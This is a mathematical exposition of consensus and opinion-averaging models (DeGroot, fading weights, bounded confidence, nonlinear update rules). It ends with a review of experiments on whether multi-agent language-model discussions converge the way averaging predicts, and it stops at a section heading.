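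How fast the agents agree depends on both λ_t and T. If T has a full set of eigenvectors, we can write any disagreement as a combination of patterns, one for each eigenvalue μ of T other than 1. Round t multiplies each pattern by 1 − λ_t(1 − μ). For two agents moving to their midpoint, μ is 0. For four agents in a line, each averaging equally over itself and its neighbours, the largest μ is μ_2, about 0.73. If λ_t is 1/(t+1), the line's slowest pattern shrinks roughly like t^(−0.27). To cut disagreement to a tenth, the pair needs ten times as many rounds, while the line needs nearly 5,000 times as many.

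Since the slowest pattern outlasts the others, it accounts for nearly all the disagreement that remains late on. If the agents have opinions on several issues, the same pattern dominates on each, so agents who differ on one issue tend to differ on the others in the same proportions. This is why DeMarzo and colleagues' model produces "uni-dimensional" opinions, where people differ along a single left-right line before they agree.

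An infinite sum can also grow so slowly that the guarantee is nearly useless. With λ_t close to 1/(t ln t), the total grows like the logarithm of a logarithm, and the gap between A and B shrinks like 1/ln t, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of rounds, for instance from a thousand to a million. In a discussion of a few rounds, the total weight over those rounds matters much more than whether the infinite sum diverges.

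### A sharp threshold

If λ_t is 1/(t+1)^p, A and B agree when p is 1 but not when p is 1.001. *Approaching consensus can be delicate when positions harden* (Cohen, Hajnal and Newman, 1986) proves that a tiny change in a parameter can also determine whether agents agree when the weights are random. Its examples are products of random weight matrices that depend on a continuous parameter. Every matrix is "scrambling", which means that any two agents both give positive weight to at least one common agent, so τ is below 1 in every round. Even so, as the parameter changes smoothly, the probability that the differences between agents vanish for all starting opinions jumps from 1 to 0.

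The probability of full agreement jumps at the threshold, but the amount of remaining disagreement may not. With an exponent of 2, half the original gap between A and B remains forever. An exponent of 1.1 also prevents full agreement, but the remaining gap is only about one twenty-thousandth of the original, too small for anyone watching to notice. So near the threshold, whether a group satisfies the divergent-sum condition can be practically undetectable and matters little in practice.

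### When the links change as well

DeMarzo and colleagues keep T fixed. Uribe and Jadbabaie let the network change, requiring only that the links from each block of B rounds together form a connected network. Their agents also keep receiving evidence about an unknown fact. In each round, an agent raises its neighbours' beliefs to powers, multiplies the results, and then updates on its own new observation. In log-odds, this is ordinary weighted averaging plus a term for the new evidence, so whether the agents agree again depends on a product of weight matrices.

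In round t, every active link has a weight of at least a fixed fraction of λ_t, and each agent's total peer weight is at most another fixed fraction of it. Uribe and Jadbabaie's condition concerns the product of the B values of λ in each block. If we number the blocks by k, it is

k · λ_(kB) · λ_(kB+1) · … · λ_(kB+B−1) → ∞

So the product must fall more slowly than 1/k. If the weights fade smoothly, this means λ must fall more slowly than k^(−1/B). For example, if it takes three rounds to connect the group, the weights can fall like k^(−1/4), but k^(−1/2) is too fast.

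Uribe and Jadbabaie's proof also uses coin tosses. If the toss in round t is heads, the group applies a full averaging matrix A_t for that round's links. A block in which every toss is heads connects the whole group, and the probability of such a block is the product of its λ values. If those products add up to infinity, such blocks keep occurring, and they conclude that the group agrees. They also present a converse, that faster fading leaves some agents uncertain forever on a sufficiently large network, and so they call the condition both necessary and sufficient.

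The converse is false. Uribe and Jadbabaie assume that k times the product has a finite limit and infer that the products have a finite sum. But if B = 1 and λ_k = 1/k, the limit is 1 and the sum is infinite. In this case, the theorem of DeMarzo and colleagues guarantees agreement for a fixed T.

Uribe and Jadbabaie's simulation uses a sequence of this kind. Ten agents stand in a line whose links are active only in every third round, and only the first agent receives informative evidence. With a constant λ of 0.5, all the agents learn the truth in around 100 rounds, and with λ_k = k^(−1/3), they learn it in around 1,000. With λ_k = 1/k, the tenth agent still hasn't learned it after ten million rounds. Uribe and Jadbabaie attribute this to matrices that don't produce agreement. But the matrices do produce agreement if the weights along the line are fixed, because the line is the same each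 time it is active and the values of λ_k in those rounds, 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9 + ..., have an infinite sum.

The simulation looks like a failure because heads in rounds with active links are so rare. The expected number in ten million rounds is only about five, and it takes at least nine for evidence to get from the first agent to the tenth. The simulation would have to run for about 900 billion rounds to raise the expected number to nine.

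### Multiplying out a block

For larger B there is a further problem with the converse. Even if all-heads blocks do stop occurring, influence can still cross the group, because one link can act in one block and the next link much later. For B = 2 with the same λ in both rounds, the product for a block is

(1 − λ)² I + λ(1 − λ)(A₁ + A₂) + λ² A₂A₁

Only the last term requires two heads. The middle term already contains every link from both rounds, with a weight of order λ, and for small λ it is much larger than the last term. For a general B, each link in the block also appears in the product with a weight of order λ, even though the chance of B heads is of order λ^B. This suggests that the sum of the λ_t should determine whether the agents agree, whatever B is.

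Another round of coin flipping turns the suggestion into a proof. Assume that the weights fade to zero smoothly, meaning that the largest λ in a block is never more than a fixed multiple of the smallest. We toss one coin per block, with a probability of heads proportional to the largest λ in that block. With a large enough constant of proportionality, we can write the block's product as a blend of the identity (for tails) and a weight matrix (for heads) in which every agent has a self-weight of at least one half and every link from the block has a weight above some fixed δ. This matrix alone connects the whole group, so by the theorem for changing links, every n − 1 heads multiply the spread by a factor below one. If the λ_t add up to infinity, heads keep coming and the spread goes to zero.

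If the sum is finite, the late-start argument still works, because it doesn't depend on T being fixed. For smoothly fading weights, an infinite sum is therefore both necessary and sufficient for agreement from every starting round, for every B. This means weights can fade faster than k^(−1/B) and the agents can still agree. In the earlier group of three at 0, 0.5 and 1, agent 2 averages with each of the others in turn. If the peer weight is half of t^(−3/4), it fades faster than the limit of k^(−1/2) for B = 2, but the spread is still below 0.001 after 10,000 rounds.

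Minyi Huang had already proved much of this in *Stochastic Approximation for Consensus with General Time-Varying Weight Matrices* (2010). Weights of order t^(−γ) produce agreement when 1/2 < γ ≤ 1, if the links connect the group over blocks of time of bounded length. The agents are engineered systems whose messages contain random errors, and the weights are deliberately made to fade. If the peer weights stayed constant, new errors would keep disturbing the opinions forever. With fading weights, the total variance that the errors add is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is finite if γ is above 1/2. Keeping γ at or below 1 ensures that the weights don't fade too fast for the agents to agree.

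*Stochastic Approximation for Consensus* (Huang, 2012) gives the full proof, which ranks the agents by opinion in every round instead of using coin tosses. The highest opinion never rises, so it converges to a limit. If the second-highest opinion kept dropping well below that limit, the top agent would be averaging its opinion with much lower ones. By the time any other agent's opinion had climbed back, the top agent's would have fallen below the limit too, which is impossible. The second-highest opinion must therefore converge to the same limit, and the same argument applies to each lower rank in turn. The proof also allows message delays, provided they are bounded.

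### Strong and weak links in the same block

The block argument depends on smoothness. If strong and weak rounds alternate, a group can satisfy Uribe and Jadbabaie's condition and still disagree, so their condition is not always sufficient either.

Suppose agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand in a line, and each block has two rounds. In the strong round, agent 2 takes half of its next opinion from agent 1, agent 3 takes half of its next opinion from agent 4, and agents 1 and 4 listen to nobody. In the weak round of block k, all neighbours listen to each other, but each gives a neighbour a weight of only k^(−3/4). Every block connects the whole group. The product of the two weights is k^(−3/4)/2, and k times this product goes to infinity, as the condition requires.

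Agents 1 and 2 start block 100 at 0, and agents 3 and 4 start it at 1. In the weak round, agent 2 moves toward agent 3 by roughly k^(−3/4). The next strong round takes it halfway back to agent 1. Agent 1 hears only from agent 2, which stays close to it, and gives agent 2 a small weight. Agent 1 therefore moves by about k^(−3/4) times k^(−3/4), or k^(−3/2), and those movements have a finite sum. The same happens at the other end of the line. The group settles into two camps about 0.68 apart, although the weight between the camps adds up to infinity.

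In terms of coins, blocks with two heads keep occurring, but they are separated by longer and longer runs in which only the strong round comes up heads. Each such run brings agents 2 and 3 back to their own ends of the line. The three agents with growing gaps between contacts had the same problem. The example also shows that a divergent sum of weights does not guarantee agreement on every network. Kivinen and Tumennasan give another example of a divergent sum without agreement. For that reason, their own condition, which also covers nonlinear rules, multiplies weights over several rounds.

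### What reciprocity adds

Touri and Nedić's condition on sets of agents that may change from round to round has a simpler version for fixed sets, called the infinite flow property. For every split of the group into two camps, the weight crossing between them, counted in both directions, must add up to infinity over all rounds. Agreement from every starting round requires this property. If the total for some split is finite, then after some round less than one unit of weight remains to cross. Suppose the agents start there, with one camp at 0 and the other at 1. The highest opinion in the lower camp can rise by at most the weight its members give to the upper camp, and the lowest opinion in the upper camp can fall by at most the weight its members give to the lower camp. These two changes total less than 1, so the camps never agree.

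Proskurnikov and colleagues describe a stronger necessary condition. A link is persistent if its weights over all rounds add up to infinity. For the agents to agree from every starting round, some agent must be able to reach all the others along persistent links. At most one agent's total peer weight can therefore be finite. In the example of the two camps, every link between neighbours is persistent in both directions, so the group meets this condition as well but still disagrees.

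When influence is reciprocal, infinite flow is also sufficient for agreement. Bolouki and Malhamé show this in *Theorems about Ergodicity and Class-Ergodicity of Chains* for groups whose agents keep a minimum self-weight and which meet the cut-balance condition of Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis with a fixed limit on the imbalance. Under this condition, in every round, any camp gives the rest at most a fixed multiple of the weight it receives from them. The peer weights do not have to fade smoothly.

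The reason is easiest to see if the weights are equal in both directions, so that agent i gives agent j exactly what j gives i. The sum of the k highest opinions can then never rise, because no agent's opinion counts more than once in total among the new opinions of any k agents. This holds for every k, so the sums all converge, and so does the opinion at each rank. If the group doesn't agree, then two neighbouring ranks have opinions that stay some distance g apart, with k agents above the gap. Any weight that crosses the gap lowers the sum of the k highest opinions by at least g times that weight. The sum can fall only a finite distance, so the total weight across the gap is finite. An agent could change sides only by giving substantial weight to the other side or, because of the minimum self-weight, by substantially lowering the sum. Either can happen only finitely many times, so the membership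 of the two sides eventually stops changing. The flow between them is then finite, which contradicts the infinite flow property.

The two camps in the example will agree if we make the strong links within each camp reciprocal, even with the weak links between camps unchanged. Whenever agent 2 listens to agent 1, agent 1 now also listens to agent 2, and likewise for agents 3 and 4. Each strong round then moves both members of a camp to their midpoint, so agent 1 takes on half of whatever agent 2 picked up from the other camp. Block k shrinks the gap by a share of about k^(−3/4), and these shares add up to infinity. If the agents start in block 100 as before, the gap falls below 0.01 within 300 blocks.

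Bolouki and Malhamé show that opinions in such groups settle even if some split has only a finite flow, just as they do when reciprocal weights stay above a minimum. They also show that if a group's opinions always settle in this way, they will still do so after small changes to the weights, as long as the changes have a finite total over all rounds.

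## Agreement without linear updates

The theorem for changing links also holds if agents set their weights in response to one another's opinions, so it covers many more update rules than it might seem to. Suppose an agent sees opinions ranging from 0.2 to 0.8, including its own, and moves to 0.35 for whatever reason. Since 0.35 is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, the move is a weighted average of the lowest and highest opinions. Kivinen and Tumennasan note that any update within the range of visible opinions can be described this way. The weights may differ every time, but they are never negative and always sum to one.

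Agents can reach agreement without a linear update rule. Keeping each new opinion within the range of the agents' current opinions is not enough, because an agent that never changes its opinion also stays within that range. Agents have to move far enough inward.

### How far inward is enough

In a two-agent example from Kivinen and Tumennasan, the agents can disagree forever even though every step goes inward. If agent 1 is below 1/4 and agent 2 is above 3/4, agent 1 moves halfway to 1/4 and agent 2 moves halfway to 3/4. Otherwise, both move to their midpoint. Starting from 0 and 1, they move to 0.125 and 0.875, then to 0.1875 and 0.8125. They keep approaching 1/4 and 3/4 in ever smaller steps, so they always stay more than 1/2 apart.

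Luc Moreau's *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems* gives a condition that rules this out. Unless an agent and its neighbours already agree, its next opinion must lie in a closed set strictly inside the range of their opinions. This set must vary continuously with the opinions and may depend on the current links, but not on the round. No such set exists in the example, because agent 1's step shrinks to zero as its opinion nears 1/4, even though agent 2's opinion is still far away.

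Under Moreau's condition, disagreement at any given level shrinks at some minimum rate. For example, the sets of opinions with a spread between 0.1 and 1 form a closed and bounded region, and a positive continuous quantity has a positive minimum on such a region. So while the spread exceeds 0.1, it must fall by at least some fixed amount over a long enough block of rounds. The same argument applies to every level above zero, so the spread cannot stall before reaching zero. The connection requirements are the same as for linear averaging over changing links.

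Moreau applies this to moving particles that each adopt the average direction of nearby particles. The formula for an average direction uses sines and cosines and is not linear in the angles, but the result lies strictly between the angles if they all fall within the same half circle.

*On Conditions for Convergence to Consensus* (Lorenz and Lorenz, 2008) requires less of the individual agents. The group's range of opinions must shrink in each round by at least an amount that depends only on the current opinions, and the update rules must not become arbitrarily steep. Suppose three agents stand at the corners of a triangle and each moves to the midpoint of the other two. They all land on edges rather than strictly inside the triangle, so Moreau's theorem doesn't apply. But each new triangle has sides half as long as the last, so the group converges to consensus.

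Lorenz and Lorenz's theorem does not cover agents whose weights on their peers fade to zero. As the weights fade, each agent's update rule approaches keeping its current opinion, and the guaranteed shrinkage for a given set of opinions goes to zero. Lorenz and Lorenz give two examples in which their condition fails. The agents reach agreement with a peer weight of 1/t but not with 4^(−t).

### Weights on the highest and lowest opinions

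Kivinen and Tumennasan's own theorem does cover fading. They keep the links fixed and describe each update by its position within the visible range:

next opinion = (1 − α) · lowest visible + α · highest visible

So α is the weight on the highest visible opinion, and β = 1 − α is the weight on the lowest. Let α_t be the smallest α that any agent could have in round t, whatever the opinions, and define β_t in the same way. Suppose the network is connected and aperiodic, so that after some number of rounds θ each agent's opinion can have reached everyone. Then

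D(t+θ) ≤ (1 − α_t α_(t+1) ⋯ α_(t+θ−1) − β_t β_(t+1) ⋯ β_(t+θ−1)) · D(t)

The proof replaces every agent's rule with a more pessimistic one that always puts exactly α_t on the highest visible opinion. This rule never gives a higher result than the real one, and raising one agent's opinion never lowers anyone's result under it. The proof then lowers everyone except the top agent to the group's lowest opinion, so the real opinions are at least as high as the ones it calculates. After one round, all agents who listen to the top agent are at least α_t of the way from the lowest opinion to the highest. After two rounds, their own listeners are at least α_t α_(t+1) of the way up, and after θ rounds everyone has risen by at least a fraction of the original gap equal to the product of all θ values of α. The same argument from the other end shows that everyone is below the original top by at least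 a fraction of the gap equal to the product of the β values.

If we can pick non-overlapping blocks of θ rounds for which these products add up to infinity, the spread goes to zero, for the same reason as with two agents whose λ_t have an infinite sum. Only the products for one end of the range need to have an infinite sum. For example, if everyone adopts the highest opinion they can see, α is 1 and β is 0, and the group agrees within θ rounds. Moreau's theorem excludes this rule because it puts new opinions on the edge of the range.

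The theorem's rate is often weak because the theorem assumes so little. For four agents in a line who average equally over themselves and their neighbours, θ is 3 and both α_t and β_t are 1/3. The theorem then guarantees a factor of 25/27 over three rounds, whereas the overlap between the rows of the matrix gives a factor of 2/3 over two rounds.

Another of their two-agent examples shows that the condition is also not necessary. If the agents are at most 0.5 apart, each gives the other's opinion a weight of 3/4. If they are further apart, that weight is 1 − 2^(−t)/4, where t counts rounds from zero, so in later rounds they would come closer to swapping opinions. α_t and β_t are both 2^(−t)/4, and together they add up to only 1 over all rounds. But in round 0 the weight is 3/4 in both cases, which halves any gap. The agents are then at most 0.5 apart, so the gap keeps halving. The condition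 fails because α_t is a worst case over all possible opinions, including ones that this group never holds after the first round.

Kivinen and Tumennasan prove a result under a weaker assumption for opinions that are known to settle. If the sum of α_t + β_t over all t is infinite, at least two agents must share either the highest or the lowest final opinion, so the agents cannot all end up with different opinions.

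### Averaging log-odds

People who combine probabilities often average the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), instead of the probabilities themselves. Kivinen and Tumennasan treat this as a special case, and Uribe and Jadbabaie's agents do it too. With z_j for agent j's log-odds, the rule is

z_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij z_j(t)

All the results for linear averaging apply to z. Because a higher z always means a higher x, agents that agree on z also agree on x, and vice versa, as long as their starting probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

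When agents average their log-odds, the equivalent weights on their probabilities depend on their opinions. Two agents at 0.01 and 0.5 who give each other equal weight in log-odds meet at 0.091, whereas the ordinary average is 0.255. Someone who assumed ordinary averaging would conclude that the agent at 0.01 had 83 percent of the weight. An agent who is certain pulls everybody else to certainty, however little weight they give it. If one agent is at 0 and another is at 1, the rule is undefined.

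The scale also affects how fast the agents seem to converge. Suppose two agents start at probabilities of 0.007 and 0.993, or log-odds of about −5 and 5, and halve the log-odds gap in every round. The gap between their probabilities falls by only 14 percent in the first round, then by 35 percent in the second and 45 percent in the third. An observer who tracked probabilities might think that the agents were giving each other more weight over time, although their weights never change.

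### Medians and trimmed means

A person who distrusts extreme views might take the median of the opinions around them, or drop the highest and lowest before averaging. Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani (2022), in *Dynamic Opinion Aggregation*, study a broad class of such rules, defined by three properties. If everyone agrees, no opinion changes. If some opinions rise and none fall, no agent's next opinion falls. If all opinions shift by the same amount, all the next opinions shift by that amount too. The first two properties keep every new opinion between the lowest and highest current ones, because the result cannot be lower than if everyone held the lowest opinion, or higher than if everyone held the highest.

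These rules can ignore a peer who formally has weight. In one of their examples, four agents take weighted medians:

| Agent | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With ordinary averaging, these weights produce agreement. With medians, agents who start with opinions 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 move to 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1 after one round and then stay there. Agents 1 and 2 together hold 70 percent of the weight in each of their medians, so they outvote agent 3. Agent 3 puts 60 percent of its weight on agent 4, so its median is always agent 4's opinion, and agent 4 copies agent 3 in the same way. If agents 3 and 4 start with different opinions, they swap them forever.

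Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore replace the single network of weights with two networks, one of strong influences and one of weak influences. Agent j has a strong influence on agent i if raising j's opinion always raises i's next opinion by at least a fixed share of the increase. The influence is weak if this happens for at least some opinions. The group always agrees if everyone is strongly influenced by somebody and the network of strong influences has exactly one connected, closed and aperiodic core, where "closed" means that no outsider strongly influences its members. Conversely, if the group always agrees, the network of weak influences must have such a core. For DeGroot's rule the two networks are identical, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient. For medians and trimmed means the networks can differ widely, and a group can meet the necessary condition but not the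 sufficient one, even if every member gives some weight to every other.

Their class excludes the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, because that rule anchors an agent to its first opinion. The agent still moves when everyone agrees on a different opinion, and the move can take it outside the current range of opinions.

### Listening only to similar opinions

In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's model of bounded confidence, each agent averages its own opinion equally with all others within ε of it. Here are six agents that start evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.2. Agents 5 and 6 mirror agents 2 and 1.

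| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Gap between 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.233 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.411 | 0.589 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 0.226 | 0.288 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.159 |
| 5 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.379 | 0.621 | 0.243 |
| 6 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.666 | 0.332 |

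For four rounds the group is connected and the two middle agents never move apart. But after round 4, agent 1 is close enough for agent 3 to listen to it. This new link pulls agent 3 down to 0.379. Without it, agent 3 would have moved up to 0.429. Agent 6 likewise pulls agent 4 away from agent 3. The middle agents are now too far apart to listen to each other, and the group splits permanently. This is a small example of Moreau's observation that more communication can sometimes destroy convergence.

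All the updates stay in range, every agent has some self-weight, and no positive weight is below 1/6. Links are reciprocal, since two agents are equally far from each other. As with other reciprocal links, opinions therefore settle even if the group splits. Lorenz (2007) proves this for weights that depend on the opinions, in *A Stabilization Theorem for Dynamics of Continuous Opinions*. His result implies full agreement only if the links keep the whole group connected, which in the bounded confidence model depends on the opinions themselves. Kivinen and Tumennasan nevertheless cite it as a theorem about full agreement.

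Such a split can also happen without a sharp cutoff. Lorenz and Lorenz describe two agents who start at 0 and 8 and give each other some weight at any distance. The weight decreases with distance, and this decrease gets steeper each round, so the gap between the agents never falls below 4. If the steepness were constant, the agents would eventually agree, because their weights would have a positive minimum. But if that minimum were very small, a short discussion would look the same as one with a cutoff.

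### A shrinking spread is not a Banach contraction

Banach's fixed-point theorem concerns maps that multiply the distance between any two states by at most a fixed factor below one. Such a map has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any starting state. This property is easy to confuse with the one in consensus theorems, where the disagreement among agents shrinks by a factor below one, but neither property implies the other.

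Under DeGroot's rule, a group in which everyone is at 0.3 stays there, and so does one in which everyone is at 0.7. The distance between these two states never shrinks, so the rule is not a Banach contraction, however quickly it brings the agents within a single run together. *Robust Opinion Aggregation and its Dynamics* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani, 2019) classifies its rules as "nonexpansive" maps, which never increase the largest difference between two runs but need not reduce it. Because the consensus states form a continuum of resting points, Moreau had to adapt the usual stability theory, which mostly deals with isolated ones.

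Conversely, in the earlier example, anchors of 0.2 lead A to 0.4 and B to 0.6. The difference between any two runs with the same first opinions but different current ones shrinks by at least 20 percent per round. By Banach's theorem, every such run converges to those two values. Even if A and B both currently hold 0.5, they will move apart.

Changing the starting opinions can therefore help to tell the two apart. Under the conditions of Lorenz and Lorenz, the final common opinion depends continuously on the starting opinions, whereas a Banach contraction leads to the same final state from any starting opinions.

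### Updates that slightly leave the range

Suppose agents mostly move inward but sometimes overshoot, as language models can. Let κ be the share of the spread that a round would remove without such errors. From here on, δ stands for the size of the errors, not for a minimum weight: every new opinion lies at most δ outside an interval of length (1 − κ) D(t) within the current range. The highest opinion can then be δ too high and the lowest δ too low, so

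D(t+1) ≤ (1 − κ) D(t) + 2δ

Applying this t times gives

D(t) ≤ (1 − κ)^t D(0) + (2δ/κ) · (1 − (1 − κ)^t)

The first term vanishes, so in the long run the spread is at most 2δ/κ. With δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.04 for κ = 0.5 and 0.2 for κ = 0.1. We cannot improve it without knowing more about the errors. If two agents close a share κ of their gap in every round and then each moves δ away from the other, the gap approaches exactly 2δ/κ.

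If the links connect the group only over blocks of B rounds, κ refers to a whole block and up to B errors can accumulate. Weighted averages and other nonexpansive rules do not amplify earlier errors in later rounds, so the bound at the end of each block becomes 2Bδ/κ.

The bound limits only how far apart the agents' opinions are. If every agent errs upward by δ in each round, they can agree perfectly while their shared opinion drifts upward. With δ = 0.01, the group can end up 0.3 above its highest starting opinion after thirty rounds. Under exact averaging, opinions settle whenever the spread between them shrinks to zero, but this no longer holds when updates contain errors.

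Fading peer weights make the errors much more damaging. If κ falls toward zero with the peer weight and δ stays constant, 2δ/κ grows without limit. Take the earlier example in which A and B close a share 1/(t+1) of their gap in round t, leaving 0.006 after 99 rounds. If each also moves away from the other by 0.001 per round, the gap after t rounds is

D(t) = 0.598/(t+1) + 0.001 (t+2)

The gap falls to 0.05 after about 23 rounds, then rises to 0.107 after 99 rounds and is back at 0.6 after about 600. Random, independent errors would partly cancel, but the gap would still tend to grow, roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. An infinite sum of peer weights guarantees agreement when averaging is exact, but it does not guarantee agreement here.

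The agents still reach agreement if κ_t has an infinite sum and the errors fade faster than the peer weight, meaning that δ_t/κ_t goes to zero. From some round on, 2δ_t is below 0.01 κ_t, so any excess of the spread over 0.01 shrinks by at least a share κ_t per round and goes to zero. The same argument works for any smaller positive level, so the spread itself goes to zero. If δ_t is instead a constant multiple c of κ_t, the spread is at most 2c in the limit. In Huang's engineered systems the errors are in the messages, so a fading peer weight scales them down too, but it would not scale down an error in the agent's own update.

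### Opinions with several components

An opinion about more than two options is a list of numbers, so "in range" can mean different things. Suppose three agents are each certain of a different answer, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Taking the median of each component gives (0, 0, 0), which is outside the convex hull of the three opinions and isn't a set of probabilities. But each component is still between the lowest and highest values for that component. Lorenz and Lorenz's theorem allows this looser range, while Moreau's requires opinions to stay in the convex hull.

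Averaging logarithms can violate both. Suppose one agent gives three options probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Taking the geometric mean for each option and rescaling so the total is one yields 0.425, 0.425 and 0.15. The third option ends up with 15 percent, although both agents gave it 10 percent. In log-odds between pairs of options, the same update is an ordinary average and stays within the agents' range. Lorenz and Lorenz show that their theorem still applies after a suitable change of scale, so it may cover an update that seems to leave the range.

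For linear averaging, extra dimensions do not slow agreement. All opinions can be measured along the line that joins the two agents who are farthest apart after a round. These measurements are single numbers averaged with the same weights, so the overlap proof applies to them. Their spread before the round was at most the largest distance between any two opinions, so the round multiplies that distance by at most τ(W) in any number of dimensions. Lorenz relies on the same inequality.

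If the weights depend on the opinions, dimension can matter, because two agents who share a source may both end up giving it no weight. Aab, Melnyk and Schmid (2026), in *New Contraction Bounds for Multidimensional Asymptotic Consensus in Dynamic Networks*, study a rule by which each agent moves to the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the opinions it can see. They assume that any two agents have at least one source in common in every round. The radius of the smallest ball around the whole group then shrinks in each round by a factor of at most

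√(2d/(3d+1))

for opinions with d components. This is 0.76 for two components and approaches 0.82 as d grows. The best earlier factor that did not depend on dimension was √(7/8), or about 0.94. In high dimensions, the new bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in 23 rounds instead of 69.

When opinions are single numbers, the best factor that any rule can guarantee in such networks is 1/2 for three or more agents. Aab and colleagues prove that when opinions have eight or more components, no rule that uses only the relative positions of the opinions received in the current round can guarantee this factor. With 241 or more agents, no such rule can guarantee a long-run factor below 2/3 per round.

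## The case that language-model agents behave like averagers

Anyone who builds a group of language-model agents has to decide who reads whose answers and how many rounds to run. If the agents roughly average one another's opinions, DeGroot's rule can help with both decisions before the group runs, because the weight matrix determines whether the agents will agree and how fast. The models don't have to compute averages internally. The rule can still be useful if it is wrong in its details, because small departures from it leave only a little disagreement as long as peer weights don't fade.

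Some early evidence came from agents whose opinions were numbers. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023), each agent held a number and the group had to agree on one, which the agents mostly did by averaging. But models can easily average a few numbers, and agents in real systems usually exchange arguments in prose.

### Twenty agents over eighty rounds

Yazici and colleagues tested whether agents behave like averagers when they discuss a topic in prose. Twenty agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, held 80-round discussions. Each agent began by impersonating someone who loved the topic, hated it or felt neutral about it, and a prompt repeated the stated weights after every round.

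They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the agents' scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It is about 0.41 if equal thirds of the agents start at 0, 0.5 and 1. In 50 runs about bitcoin, the average standard deviation started at around 0.4, fell along an exponential curve and levelled off near 0.1. The curve accounted for 96.5% of the variation (R² = 0.965). Across 315 runs on all topics, the average final standard deviation was 0.083. It was 0.165 in another 108 runs, where the prompts still described agents as stubborn or open-minded but gave no numerical weights.

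Neighbouring scores on the seven-point scale are 0.167 apart, so a group split evenly between two neighbouring scores has a standard deviation of 0.083, and a group split evenly between scores two points apart has one of 0.167. Putting the weights in the prompt therefore cut the typical final disagreement from the equivalent of a two-point split to that of a one-point split. The models evidently respond to the weights, even though nothing forces them to.

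Exact averaging would have removed nearly all disagreement within 80 rounds, except on the sparsest networks. Noisy scoring can't easily explain the disagreement that remained. Each agent's final opinion is an average over ten rounds, which divides noise that is independent between rounds by about 3.2. Single-round noise would therefore have to be about 0.26 to produce the remaining disagreement of 0.083, but total disagreement in the late bitcoin rounds was only about 0.1. Most of the remaining disagreement must therefore persist for several rounds, either in the agents' opinions or in the scoring of particular agents.

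### How long disagreement takes to halve

With constant weights, each round multiplies the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement by |μ_2|, the second-largest modulus among the eigenvalues of W. After t rounds, |μ_2|^t of that pattern remains. Setting this equal to one half gives the halving time:

t = ln 2 / (−ln |μ_2|)

Suppose all twenty agents each give 80 percent of the weight to their own opinion and divide the rest equally among the agents they can see. If everyone sees everyone, |μ_2| is 0.79 and the halving time is 2.9 rounds. If the agents form a ring and each sees only its two neighbours, |μ_2| is 0.99 and the halving time is 70 rounds. So in a ring each agent reads less per round, but the group may need far more rounds.

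To test the formula over a wide range of |μ_2|, Yazici and colleagues ran 113 more experiments in which the self-confident agents' stated self-weight varied between 65 and 90 percent. For 110 runs, they counted the rounds until the standard deviation first fell to half its starting value. They sorted these runs into 30 bins by |μ_2|, and the average halving time in each bin closely followed the formula. Groups with more links also agreed faster and more completely.

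This is the best evidence for the averaging view, because the weights came from the prompts and nobody adjusted them afterwards to make the curve match. But the test covers only the first halving of disagreement, and the formula describes the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly, which dominates later. In the ring, exact averagers with random starting opinions would halve their disagreement in about five rounds, because most of it is between agents who are close to each other and fades quickly. Later halvings would take 70 rounds each. When all agents see each other and have the same self-weight, all patterns fade at the same rate and the formula is exact from the start. Most of the experiments used random networks between these extremes, where exact averagers would usually converge faster at first than the formula predicts. The close match therefore shows that |μ_2| is a good guide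 to which groups agree sooner and roughly how many rounds they need, but not that each step is an average.

Self-weight also complicates the comparison. Raising it raises |μ_2|, but an agent told to put 90 percent of the weight on its own opinion would presumably be slow to change that opinion for any reason, including reasons unrelated to its peers. Comparing sparse and dense networks gives a result that is easier to interpret, because the stated self-weights follow the same rule in both and only the links differ.

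### The value they agree on

DeGroot's rule also predicts which value a group will agree on, but here those predictions were inaccurate. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.32 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about two points out of seven. When Yazici and colleagues sorted outcomes into for, neutral and against, the rule was right 32 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. When they used only for and against, it was right 60 percent of the time.

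If twenty agents start at random at 0, 0.5 or 1 and have roughly equal influence, their weighted average is usually within about 0.1 of the middle. DeGroot's rule therefore predicted a near-neutral outcome for most groups, and always guessing 0.5 would have been about as accurate. But the real groups often ended well above or below 0.5. A likely reason is that the model has a built-in opinion on each topic. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found this factor to be important in similar groups.

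The error rules out averaging with the weights in the prompts, but the agents could still be averaging with other weights. The starting opinions usually covered the whole scale, so any final value is a weighted average of them. If agents gave more weight to bitcoin's critics than to its fans, they would settle on a negative view while still averaging in every round. But a designer could then no longer infer the agents' weights from the prompts, and would have less reason to trust a halving time calculated from the weights stated there.

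### Exchanging probabilities

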